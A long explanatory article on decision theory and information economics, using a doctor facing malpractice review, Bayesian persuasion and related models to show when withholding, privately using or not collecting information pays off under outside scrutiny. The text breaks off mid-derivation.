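# Voluntary disclosure and the value of hiding private information under external scrutiny

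## What does it mean to hide information from someone who judges you?

Decision theory and information economics, the branch of economics that deals with who knows what, both study the value of hiding information under scrutiny. They consider a person or organization that has, or could get, private information relevant to a choice it must make, and that is worse off when somebody else disagrees. The information would improve the choice, but the decision maker can sometimes be better off withholding it or never looking for it.

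### A doctor and a court

A doctor sees a patient with vague symptoms, which in rare cases come from a serious disease. The doctor can treat for the disease, with unpleasant side effects, or send the patient home. If things go badly, a court may review that choice years later. The doctor is the *decision-maker*, who chooses an action and may know things that others don't. The court is the *outside party*, which judges the decision and can penalize the decision-maker. The doctor can also order a blood test. Its result is a *signal*, which is possibly noisy information about a fact that nobody can observe directly. Here, that fact is whether the patient has the disease.

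The doctor cares about the patient and about what the court will think. The further the choice is from what the court believes was right, the more the doctor can expect to lose in damages or reputation. This loss is a *disagreement penalty*, which grows with the distance between the decision-maker's action, position or belief and the outside party's view. The penalty depends on disagreement rather than error, so a doctor may be penalized for a correct reading of the case that the court disputes, or may escape penalty for a mistake that any colleague would have made.

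American malpractice law has long come close to penalising distance in this sense, because courts mainly asked whether a doctor had followed customary practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the law many state courts draw on, made custom less decisive. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that, under the new standard, doctors owe patients the skill and knowledge regarded as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances, and a jury can override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. States may adopt the change at different speeds, and many courts will continue to rely on prevailing practice.

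A smooth penalty is still a simplification. A patient who sues for negligence has to establish a duty, a breach of it, causation and damages (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*), so a doctor who disagrees with the entire profession but harms nobody owes nothing. The penalty describes what the doctor expects beforehand better than it describes any actual verdict.

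The same arrangement arises wherever one party makes a decision and another judges it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives the examples of a firm that commissions studies of an infrastructure project and shows a regulator only some of them, and of a drug company that chooses which trials to include in its application. Prosecutors gather evidence knowing that a judge will weigh it, and committee members argue and vote knowing that someone may read the minutes. The outside party usually decides the consequences after seeing less than the decision-maker did.

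### Beliefs before and after a test

A person's belief before seeing a signal is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, work through a case that fits the doctor's. One person in a thousand has the disease, so the prior is 0.1%. The test comes back positive for 99% of the people who have the disease and negative for 99% of the people who don't. Now test 100,000 people. Of the 100 who are ill, 99 test positive. Of the 99,900 who are well, 999 test positive too. That makes 1,098 positives, of whom 99 are ill, so a patient with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. In symbols, with D for the disease and + for a positive result:

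P(D | +) = P(D) × P(+ | D) / P(+) = 0.001 × 0.99 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.09

A second positive result, starting from 9% instead of 0.1%, takes the figure to 91%. (This assumes that the two tests err independently. A quirk of the patient's blood that caused one false alarm might well cause another.)

The court need not start from the same prior as the doctor, and doctors often differ among themselves. Rzepiński (2023), in *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, traces their differences to the group of patients they use for comparison, the cases they remember, and their skill, such as an ear for heart murmurs. Suppose the court, on its expert's advice, thinks that 1% of such patients have the disease. Before the test, court and doctor are less than one percentage point apart. After one positive result, the doctor is at 9% and the court at 50%. After a second, the doctor is at 91% and the court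 at 99%. Both reasoned correctly from the same results, but the first result left them 41 points apart. Enough evidence would bring their estimates together, but a little can push them further apart, and a doctor who fears disagreement has reason to care about that.

### Ways of hiding

In *open use*, the doctor orders the test and acts on the result, and the court can see the result too. In *private use*, the doctor also orders the test and acts on the result, but the court does not see it. In *not collecting*, the doctor never orders the test, so nobody has the result. Not collecting loses the benefit to the patient that private use keeps, but it also removes the risk that the result leaks.

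That second consideration now matters more in hospitals. Electronic health records keep an audit log of who opened a chart, when, from where, and which parts they viewed, and lawyers can obtain the log in a malpractice suit. Tewfik and colleagues point out that when a doctor overrides an automated warning, that is recorded too. Vendors store different amounts of detail, some entries are inaccurate, and a log can show that a doctor opened a result but not how the doctor interpreted it. Still, a doctor who would like to use information privately may in practice have to choose between using it openly and not collecting it. Doctors may already face that choice with diagnostic AI. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, modelling by the business analytics researcher Tinglong Dai suggests that doctors worried about liability consult such a tool most when they expect it to agree with them.

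A decision-maker can also hide the action itself. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, separates information about what someone did from information about how it turned out. Investors in a fund learn its return but only a limited amount about what the manager bought and sold. When Prat wrote, American funds had to publish their holdings for a single day every six months, so a manager could make the portfolio look better just before that day and undo the changes just after it. At the time, the Council of the European Union met behind closed doors and did not publish its minutes. The doctor's treatment, by contrast, is on the chart for any court to read, but the reason for it may stay hidden.

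Some secrecy has little to do with the person judging. For example, voters may accept a government keeping military information from them because a hostile country would otherwise learn it too. Prat calls this the third-party rationale and distinguishes it from secrecy that matters because of its effect on the person under scrutiny. Only the second kind is relevant here.

### Withholding and lying

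None of this is lying on the traditional definition, which requires a speaker to tell another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that nobody can therefore lie merely by not speaking. But silence can count as a statement where people have settled beforehand what it means. A Californian court convicted a prospective juror of perjury for not raising a hand, because in that setting an unraised hand meant "no". Some writers reject the distinction between withholding information and lying. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information with intent to deceive as a form of lying, whereas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement.

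Before automated records, anaesthetists wrote up a patient's blood pressure and pulse by hand and used their discretion about what to record. They could withhold an awkward reading by leaving it out, or lie by writing down a steady reading that never appeared on the monitor. Some charts showed almost no variation from moment to moment, a pattern the profession called "train tracks", and anaesthetists offered these charts as proof of a well-run operation.

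Economists who study disclosure mostly assume that the decision-maker cannot lie because it holds *verifiable evidence*, which it can show or hold back but cannot fake. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), a message must contain the truth but need not contain the whole truth. Suppose a test gave a risk score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The doctor may report "7" or "at least 5", or may in effect stay silent by reporting "between 1 and 10", but may not report "below 5". The decision-maker can still mislead, as when a prosecutor presents only the evidence that points to guilt, so an outside party can trust every item it receives and still reach the wrong conclusion. The assumption that evidence cannot be faked suits a signed laboratory report much better than a doctor's recollection of a conversation.

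### Choosing before or after the result

In Titova and Zhang's model, the sender learns the truth and then chooses the permitted message that benefits them most. The alternative is *commitment*, which means adopting a binding rule for what to disclose before knowing what the signal shows. A hospital that files every test result on the chart follows such a rule, unlike a doctor who reads each result before deciding whether to file it.

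*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which founded the modern study of such rules, assumes that the sender chooses what investigation to run and cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this commitment is a strong assumption and defend it with cases where something outside the sender enforces the rule. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first subject. A school that gives coarse grades has decided in advance how much employers will learn.

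Arieli and Stewart separate several parts of commitment in this sense. Under commitment, the outside party knows what information the decision-maker set out to gather, sees all of it, and can rely on the decision-maker not to misreport it. An institution may secure one of these without the others. Registering a trial makes public what a company set out to study, but the company could still withhold the results. A laboratory's signature prevents forgery, but the doctor can still discard the report. The *Brady* rule covers evidence that the prosecution has but does not require anyone to look for more, so a prosecutor who would rather not know can fully comply. Rules that force disclosure do not stop decision-makers from choosing not to collect information unless somebody also checks what they ought to have gathered.

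### Why spread-out beliefs can cost more

Suppose now that the doctor has already sent a patient home, so no test result can change the treatment. Let p be the court's probability that the patient had the disease. The doctor acted as if that probability were 0. Let the disagreement penalty be the square of the distance between the two, p². Suppose also that p starts at 1/2 and the test is perfect. If the court sees the result, p becomes 0 or 1 with equal chances, so the penalty is 0 or 1 and averages 1/2. If the court doesn't see the result, p stays at 1/2 and the penalty is 1/4. The doctor's expected penalty is therefore twice as large when the court learns the truth.

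The court has not become more hostile on average, because half of 0 plus half of 1 is still 1/2. A signal spreads beliefs out but leaves their average unchanged. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on what a signal can do to a rational person's beliefs, so any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal. The same is true of the blood test. Out of 100,000 people, 1,098 end up with a 9% chance of being sick and the other 98,902 with a chance of about 0.001%, and the weighted average is still 0.1%. The average stays the same because the test only sorts the same 100 sick people into two groups.

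What costs the doctor money is the shape of the penalty. A function that curves upward, as p² does, is *convex*, and the average of a convex function over spread-out values is at least as large as its value at their average. This is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved it in 1906. For a square the excess is exactly the variance of the belief:

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

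In the doctor's case that is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. A weaker test that left the court at either 1/4 or 3/4 would give an average penalty of 5/16, between 1/4 and 1/2. With a straight-line penalty of p, the average would be 1/2 whether or not the court saw anything. With a *concave* penalty, one that flattens out as it rises, such as √p, silence is worse than disclosure. The penalty for silence is about 0.71, while showing the result of a perfect test gives an average of 1/2.

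A person expects evidence to leave someone else's belief unchanged on average only if the two share the same prior. Kartik, Lee and Suen prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that a person with the lower prior expects a more informative experiment to leave the other person's belief lower on average, and that the reverse holds for a person with the higher prior. In the rare disease example, suppose the doctor's prior is 0.1% and the court's is 1%. The doctor thinks a positive result is unlikely, and so expects the test to lower the court's belief to about 0.56% on average. The court expects the same test to raise the doctor's belief to about 0.18%. Each expects the evidence to move the other's belief closer to their own. A doctor who is sure of being right may therefore want the court to see the result, despite the harm from spreading out the court's possible beliefs.

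The drop from 1/2 to 1/4 also depends on commitment. The doctor who sent the patient home and now holds a clean result loses 0 by showing it and 1/4 by keeping quiet, as long as the court infers nothing from silence. Without a binding rule, the doctor will show it. Once the court expects doctors with clean results to do this, silence no longer leaves its belief at 1/2.

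## How can a decision-maker gain by giving up information that would improve its decision?

The doctor who had already sent the patient home gave up nothing by keeping a test result from the court, because the result could no longer change the treatment. More often, the doctor could order the test before choosing a treatment, and refusing it may mean worse care for the patient. Decision theorists proved long ago that a person whom nobody judges does not benefit from refusing free information. A person under scrutiny can benefit, but only under particular conditions.

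### Why free information cannot hurt a person acting alone

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The philosopher C. D. Broad and the economist John Maynard Keynes had raised the same problem decades earlier, and several people had answered it before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage independently proved the theorem in 1954.

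The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a signal can take several values s, each with probability P(s). Write U(a | s) for the payoff that a person expects from action a once the signal has come out as s. A person who doesn't look must choose one action for all cases, and expects at best

max over a of [ sum over s of P(s) × U(a | s) ]

A person who looks can choose a different action for each value, and expects

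sum over s of P(s) × [ max over a of U(a | s) ]

Let a* be the best action for someone who hasn't seen the signal s. Whatever s shows, a* is still available, so the best action after seeing s is expected to do at least as well as a*. Averaging over signals, a person who looks therefore expects to do at least as well as one who doesn't. They expect to do equally well only if one action is best whatever the signal shows.

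*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum that wins or loses one dollar, and a tipster who charges nothing. Suppose favourable and unfavourable tips are equally likely, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a favourable tip and 30% after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the bet is worth nothing on average. With it, the bettor bets only after a favourable tip and gains an average of 20 cents across both kinds of tip. A useless tip would be worth zero, not less, because the bettor could ignore it.

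The statistician David Blackwell had already compared one source of information with another, whereas Good compared some information with none. In Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets a person attain every pattern of expected losses the other allows, where a pattern has one expected loss for each possible state of the world. This holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's result could imitate the second experiment. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as ill and well. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* points out that a person who minimises expected loss does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever their prior.

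An equivalent condition in Blackwell's paper is that the more informative experiment gives at least as high an average for every continuous convex function of the posterior. The best payoff a person can expect is a convex function of that person's belief, so the same spreading out of beliefs that doubled the doctor's expected penalty also makes a signal useful to somebody acting alone.

Even a lone person can do worse by looking if some of Good's assumptions fail. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, although the true one is odd, and a glance misleads in the same way wherever the hand points. Suppose the viewer is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the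 position is odd and the other if it is even. Someone who hasn't looked will refuse both, but someone who has looked will buy the bet that is certain to lose. Good's proof requires each possible observation to exclude all the others, whereas "51 to 53" and "52 to 54" can both be true. Philosophers dispute whether real glances work like this. Ahmed and Salow also show that people who put a special value on certainty can prefer not to look.

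### When the penalty depends only on the action

Scrutiny affects a different assumption, that the utility of an act depends only on the act and the state of the world. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and writes out the formula behind it, which includes this assumption.

Many penalties fit that formula. Suppose a hospital fines doctors according to how far they depart from a printed protocol. The fine for a given action is the same whether or not the doctor ordered a test, so the doctor's total loss still depends only on the action and the truth. The theorem therefore applies, and the doctor cannot expect to lose by looking at a free result, though a heavy fine may make the result nearly useless because the doctor will follow the protocol almost regardless.

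A decision-maker can therefore gain by hiding information only if the penalty depends on what somebody knows or has seen. For example, a court may change its view of the right treatment once it sees the test result. The penalty may also depend on what the decision-maker believes, regardless of what it does. In either case, the decision-maker can still ignore the signal, but doing so no longer restores the payoff it would have had without the signal.

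### A worked example

The doctor chooses a dose a, measured in milligrams above or below the standard one. Nobody can observe the patient's ideal dose, θ. An error in the dose causes a loss of (a − θ)². The court forms its own estimate b of the ideal dose, and the doctor expects a penalty of λ(a − b)². The *penalty weight* λ, here 0.5, is how heavily disagreement with the court counts relative to an error in the dose.

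The doctor and the court both expect the standard dose to be about right, but the doctor is much surer. The doctor's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 5, written N(0, 5), and the court's is N(0, 30). The doctor thus thinks that ideal doses rarely differ from the standard by more than 4 or 5 milligrams, while the court allows for about 11. A blood test gives a reading s, which equals θ plus random noise with variance 20.

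After the test, each of them multiplies the reading by a number k to get a new estimate. This is their *responsiveness*, meaning how far a person's estimate moves for each unit by which the signal differs from what that person expected:

k = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The doctor gives the reading a weight of 5/25, or 0.2, and the court gives it 30/50, or 0.6. A reading of 5 therefore moves the doctor's estimate to 1 and the court's to 3.

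The averages below are based on the doctor's expectations, because the doctor decides whether to order the test. The doctor expects readings to have mean 0 and variance 25, the sum of 5 and 20. Apart from a fixed amount, every cost in the example is proportional to the square of the reading, which averages 25. Each cost after a reading of 5 therefore equals its average over all readings.

The test cuts the doctor's uncertainty about θ from a variance of 5 to one of 5 × 20/25, or 4. If the doctor's new estimate is μ, the expected loss from giving dose a is

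4 + (a − μ)² + λ(a − b)²

and the dose that makes this smallest is

a = (μ + λb) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.5, that is a weighted average in which the doctor's estimate counts for two-thirds and the court's for one-third.

Under open use, a reading of 5 puts the doctor's estimate at 1 and the court's at 3, so the doctor gives 1.67. The decision error is 4 + 0.67², or 4.44, and the penalty is 0.5 × 1.33², or 0.89. If the doctor doesn't collect the result, both estimates stay at 0 and the doctor gives the standard dose. The error is 5.00 and there is no penalty. Under private use, the doctor's estimate is 1 and the court's stays at 0, so the doctor gives 0.67. The error is 4 + 0.33², or 4.11, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.67², or 0.22.

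| | Decision error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 4.44 | 0.89 | 5.33 |
| Not collecting | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Private use | 4.11 | 0.22 | 4.33 |

Without the test, the dose is worse than under open use, but the doctor is still better off because the penalty avoided is larger than the added loss from error. Ordering the test openly and then giving the standard dose regardless of the result would not help, because the doctor would lose 5.00 from errors and 0.5 × 3², or 4.50, from penalties.

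Using the test privately gives the same result as in the hospital with the printed protocol, because the court's view stays fixed at 0. The test is then worth 5.00 − 4.33, or 0.67, to the doctor, compared with 1.00 if there were no penalty. In general, when the outside view is fixed, the penalty multiplies the value of the test by 1/(1 + λ), so the value shrinks toward zero as the penalty grows but never becomes negative.

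Under the court's prior, giving every patient the standard dose leads to an average squared error of 30, and using the test openly would reduce that to about 15.6. The court therefore thinks the doctor passed up a test that would have nearly halved the error, while the doctor thinks the test would have cut it by about a ninth. Both calculations are correct given their priors, so how much the patient has lost depends on whose prior is closer to the truth.

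### How different the two readings must be

Write k for the doctor's responsiveness and k′ for the court's. When the doctor chooses the best dose, the penalty and the concession to the court's view together cost λ/(1 + λ) times the squared distance between the two estimates. Call that fraction w, which is one-third here, and let V be the variance of the readings the doctor expects. The totals are then

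open use: 4 + w(k′ − k)²V

private use: 4 + wk²V

not collecting: 4 + k²V

Private use always beats not collecting, because w is less than 1. Open use costs more than private use when k′ − k is greater than k, that is, when the court's responsiveness is more than twice the doctor's. It costs more than not collecting when

k′/k > 1 + √(1 + 1/λ)

When the penalty weight λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 + √3, or about 2.73, so the example's ratio of 3 is above it. The threshold rises to 4.32 when λ is 0.1 and falls towards 2 when λ is very large.

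Responsiveness cannot exceed 1, so a doctor whose own k is at least 0.5 never gains by hiding the test. A k below 0.5 means that the doctor's prior variance is smaller than the test's noise variance, so hiding can help only a doctor who was already fairly confident relative to the quality of the evidence. A court that responds less than the doctor never gives a reason to hide either, since the distance between k and a smaller k′ cannot exceed k.

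If doctor and court have identical priors of N(0, 5), they agree after every reading. Open use then gives a total loss of 4.00, the lowest possible, against 4.33 for private use. So in this example scrutiny alone isn't enough to make hiding worthwhile. The doctor must also expect the court to read the same result differently, though not necessarily because their priors differ. A court that shared the doctor's prior but believed the test's noise variance was 3.3, when it was really 20, would also have a responsiveness of 0.6. Jurors who trust a laboratory report too much could make this kind of mistake.

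All of this assumes that the doctor and the court start with the same mean. If they don't, open evidence also helps by pulling the court towards the doctor. With the other numbers unchanged, open use beats not collecting once the prior means are more than about 1.1 milligrams apart, and beats private use once they are more than about 1.9 milligrams apart.

### If the court can read the dose

The figure of 4.33 for private use rests on the strong assumption that the court infers nothing from the dose itself. Under private use the doctor gives 0.133 milligrams for each unit of the reading, so a court that knew this rule could deduce a reading of 5 from a dose of 0.67 and move its estimate to 3. The penalty would then be 0.5 × 2.33², or 2.72, and the total would be 6.83. This is worse than open use because the doctor chose the dose to suit a court that did not know the reading.

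The doctor can prevent the inference by giving the same dose whatever the test shows, but then the test does no good and the total returns to 5.00. Changing the dose only after extreme readings would reveal less but would ignore most of the results. To keep the full benefit of using the test privately, the doctor must hide the dose as well as the result, but the dose is usually recorded on the patient's chart.

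This objection does not apply if the doctor never orders the test, because a doctor who has no result cannot reveal one through the dose. The comparison of 5.00 with 5.33 therefore still holds, provided the court knows that the doctor never ordered the test. A court that suspected a hidden result might draw inferences from a standard dose too.

### Information that spoils insurance

Economists had found other ways for information to do harm, none of which require a judge. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) described a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn in one future state of the world and 80 in the other. Someone who secretly learns which state is coming can trade at the old prices and end up with 333 units in the first state or 200 in the second. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone keeps what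 they had, so the community should pay nothing for the information.

People whose holdings differ may even pay to keep information from coming out before they trade. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and another the reverse, with wet and dry years equally likely. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 bushels for certain. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky one has no reason to share, so each faces an even chance of 100 bushels or nothing. A farmer whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the harvest would give up as much as 25 of the 50 bushels to prevent the forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that a risk-averse community "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state of the world before trading.

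The forecast harms the farmers only if it comes before they sign their agreement. They are harmed even though they agree about the weather before and after the forecast, whereas in the dosing example the harm disappears when doctor and court agree.

Hirshleifer added that news can also redirect investment. Farmers who know the year will be dry can plant for it, and this gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together and identifies conditions under which the loss is larger, making public information undesirable even when it is free and precise.

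### Information that changes how others play

In a game, a player can end up worse off just because others know that the player is informed. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to its owner, and is always worth 20 more to a buyer. If neither knows the car's value, it is worth 50 on average to the owner and 70 to the buyer, so they can trade at 60 and each gain 10 on average.

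Now suppose the owner inspects the car, and the buyer knows this but not what the inspection showed. An owner with a good car won't sell for less than 100, and at that price an owner with a bad car would sell too. The buyer values the average car at 70, so he refuses. Only bad cars are sold, at a price between 0 and 20. If that price is 10, the owner and the buyer each gain 10 half the time, or 5 on average. An owner who could inspect in secret would sell bad cars at 60 and keep the good ones, gaining 30 on average.

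Like the doctor, the owner does best with secret information and may prefer having none to being openly informed, but for a different reason. The buyer never sees the result and does not dispute the owner's judgment, but the buyer's response to learning that the owner has looked harms the owner. In the dosing example, the court changes its estimate only when it sees the reading or works it out, not merely because it knows the doctor ordered a test.

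Because players respond to what they learn, an outsider can also influence a game by choosing what to tell them. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven" who does not play but holds information that matters to the players. They identify which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player would want to deviate alone, and use those outcomes to calculate what the information is worth to the maven.

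*Positive Value of Information in Games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2002) identifies a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. Broadly, these are games in which one outcome is best for all the better-informed players, and a person deciding alone is a special case.

### Information that everyone overuses

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, come closest to the dosing example, because people in their model lose both by missing the truth and by straying from others. A large number of people each choose an action. Each wants it to be close to an unknown state θ, with weight 1 − r, and close to everyone else's actions, with weight r. Everybody sees one public signal, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. The best action is

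a = (1 − r) × (own estimate of θ) + r × (expected average action)

This is the doctor's dose formula, with r = λ/(1 + λ) and the crowd's average action replacing the court's estimate.

People in this model rationally rely too heavily on the public signal. Everyone else has seen it, so it helps them predict what others will do as well as θ. Let α be the precision of the public signal (1 divided by its noise variance) and β the precision of each private signal. The best estimate of θ gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), but in equilibrium people give it a larger weight, α/(α + β(1 − r)).

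For example, suppose r is 0.75 and the noise variance is 1 for each private signal and 8 for the public signal. The most accurate estimate of θ would give the public signal a weight of one-ninth, but people give it one-third. Their average squared distance from θ is then 1.33, compared with 1.00 without the public signal. Errors in private signals differ from person to person, whereas an error in the public signal pushes everybody in the same direction.

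Morris and Shin count only the distance from θ as a loss to society, because in their model the gains from guessing what others will do come at other people's expense. They prove that more precise private information always helps, but that a more precise public signal can hurt, only when r exceeds 0.5 (λ above 1) and people's private signals are precise enough. They suggest that a central bank facing well-informed markets should publish more only if it can be very precise. As an example of this concern, they mention Australia's switch from monthly to quarterly trade figures, which people hoped would spare financial markets the noise in the monthly numbers.

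A λ of 0.5 is too low for this effect, yet it was enough to make the doctor skip the test. The two cases also differ in who would want to hide the information. No individual in Morris and Shin's crowd would gain by refusing to look at the public signal, because one person's choice does not change what the others do, so Good's theorem applies to each of them separately. The loss arises only because they all look, and only somebody outside the crowd, such as the central bank, has a reason to withhold the signal.

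Economists disagree about how often public information does this kind of harm. Lars Svensson replied in a paper subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, and the model's formulas give that reading some support. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only when α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. That product is never more than β/8, so the public signal would have to be less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. A public signal is also better than none whenever α exceeds (2r − 1)β, which is always true if the public signal is at least as precise as the private ones.

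The result also depends on people reasoning through many steps about what others think others think. According to *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, public information always improves welfare in the model if people reason through only the few steps that experiments suggest. Chan (2021) finds in *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed* that when only some people have private signals, the gain from a more precise public signal always exceeds the loss from neglecting the private ones.

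## How does the shape of the penalty decide whether revealing a signal helps?

In the dosing example, the doctor gained by skipping the test only because the court would have read the result differently than the doctor would. But even when everyone has the same prior and interprets every result the same way, a decision-maker can gain from ignorance if it has to answer for a position it can no longer revise. Whether a signal helps then depends on how the penalty curves as beliefs change. Economists call the study of such problems *information design*. They take people's choices and payoffs as given and ask how much those people should learn. The field's main tool comes from a problem that game theorists worked on in the 1960s.

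### When using a secret gives it away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler considered two players who repeatedly play the same small game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The game has two versions, A and B, and only one player knows which they are playing. Both players see every move. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents three of their examples, all with A and B equally likely at the start.

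In one of them, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The informed player wins 1 for Top and Left in version A, or for Bottom and Right in version B, and otherwise wins nothing. In a single round, the informed player would choose Top in A and Bottom in B. Over many rounds this fails, because the opponent sees the first move, works out the version, and from then on plays Right in A and Left in B. The informed player does better to ignore the version and choose at random each round, which wins an average of 1/4 a round. The doctor had the same problem when the dose let the court work out the blood test.

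With different payoffs, the informed player does better by revealing the secret. Suppose the informed player can never win, but loses 1 if the choices are Bottom and Right in A, or Top and Left in B. By playing Top in A and Bottom in B, the player reveals the secret to the opponent but never loses. A player who ignores the secret loses an average of 1/4 a round.

In Renault's remaining example, which has larger payoffs, the informed player wins nothing in the long run by either using the secret openly or ignoring it, but wins 1 per round by disclosing it partially. The player picks a row at the start and keeps to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in version A and 1/4 in version B. The opponent then thinks A is 75% likely after seeing Top, or 25% likely after seeing Bottom, and learns nothing more from later rounds.

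Let u(p) be what the informed player can win per round by ignoring the secret when the opponent gives A the probability p. This is p(1 − p), a concave function, in the game that rewards secrecy, and −p(1 − p), a convex function, in the game that rewards openness. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of any such game is the lowest concave curve lying on or above u. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend half of this result to players who care about a long-run feature of play other than the average payoff. The informed player can still guarantee the same amount, but the opponent may no longer be able to prevent the player from getting more.

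### Reading the best rule off a curve

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the informed player's opening moves don't affect a long-run average, so they serve only as a signal. The same mathematics therefore applies when someone tries to influence a single decision by choosing what others will learn.

The main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" has a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that uncovers the whole truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and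 to 30 of the 70 who are not. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and still convicts all 60, because half of them are guilty.

A graph of the payoff v(p), where p is the belief that everybody shares, shows which signal is best. If a signal moves that belief either down to a or up to b, the chance of ending at b must be (p − a)/(b − a), because posteriors have to average to the prior. The average payoff is then the height at p of the straight line that joins the curve at a to the curve at b. The best signal with two results is therefore the one whose line is highest at p. With only two possible states, signals with more results can do no better.

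Repeat this for every p, and the greatest heights trace out a second curve, V(p). This is the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve lying on or above v. In the prosecutor's case, v is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from there on. The highest line over 0.3 runs from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 1/2, and its height there is 0.6. The ends of the line are the two posteriors, and Bayes' rule gives the signal that produces them:

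P(result | state) = P(state | result) × P(result) / P(state)

For an innocent defendant and a result that points to guilt, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

Revealing nothing leaves the belief at p and gives a payoff of v(p), while the best rule gives V(p). Revealing nothing is therefore optimal exactly where v(p) = V(p), which is where the payoff curve touches its closure. Where the closure lies above the curve, the gap is the value of the best signal. No signal can help if some straight line through the curve at p has the whole curve on or below it. Such a line exists at every point on a concave curve, but only at the two ends of a strictly convex one. The closure of a strictly convex curve is the straight line joining those ends, and revealing everything achieves it.

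### An activity that may be harmful

Suppose a decision-maker runs an activity that may be harmful, and the shared belief is that it is harmful with probability p. Continuing gains 1 if the activity is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful, so its expected value is 1 − 2p. Stopping is worth 0, so the decision-maker continues as long as p is below 1/2.

It has also publicly called the activity safe, and it pays the squared distance between that position and the outside party's belief. The position gives harm a probability of 0 and safety a probability of 1, while the outside party gives them p and 1 − p. The gap is p on each count, so the penalty is p² + p², or 2p². Everybody sees the result of any test, and the payoff curve is

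v(p) = max(1 − 2p, 0) − 2p²

At p = 0.2, a decision-maker who reveals nothing gets 0.52, which is the decision's value of 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.08. A perfect test would raise the decision's value to 0.8, because the decision-maker would stop in the one case in five where the activity does harm. But the decision-maker would then face a penalty of 2 in that case, or 0.40 on average. Because the test would add 0.20 to the decision's value and 0.32 to the average penalty, the total would fall to 0.40.

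A private test would yield 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 if the outside party learned nothing from what happened next. But stopping would reveal the result, so the only way to reveal nothing here is not to run the test.

Now let the penalty be λp² for any penalty weight λ, and take p below 1/2. The two totals are

revealing nothing: 1 − 2p − λp²

revealing everything: (1 − p) − λp

Subtracting one from the other, full revelation is worse when p < λp(1 − p), that is, when

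λ > 1/(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 the threshold is 1.25. In the inequality before it, the left side, p, is the chance that the test prevents harm, and the right side is the extra penalty. When p is above 1/2, the same steps give a threshold of 1/p. Neither threshold exceeds 2, so at λ = 2 full revelation never beats silence, though the two tie at p = 1/2.

Silence is not always the best rule even so, because the decision-maker could also reveal something in between. The payoff curve with λ = 2 consists of two concave arcs that meet at p = 1/2, where its slope jumps from −4 to −2. That jump makes a dent, and the concave closure bridges it with a straight line that touches the left arc at some belief a and the right arc at some belief b. At both points the line must have the slope of the curve:

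−2 − 4a = −4b, so b = a + 1/2

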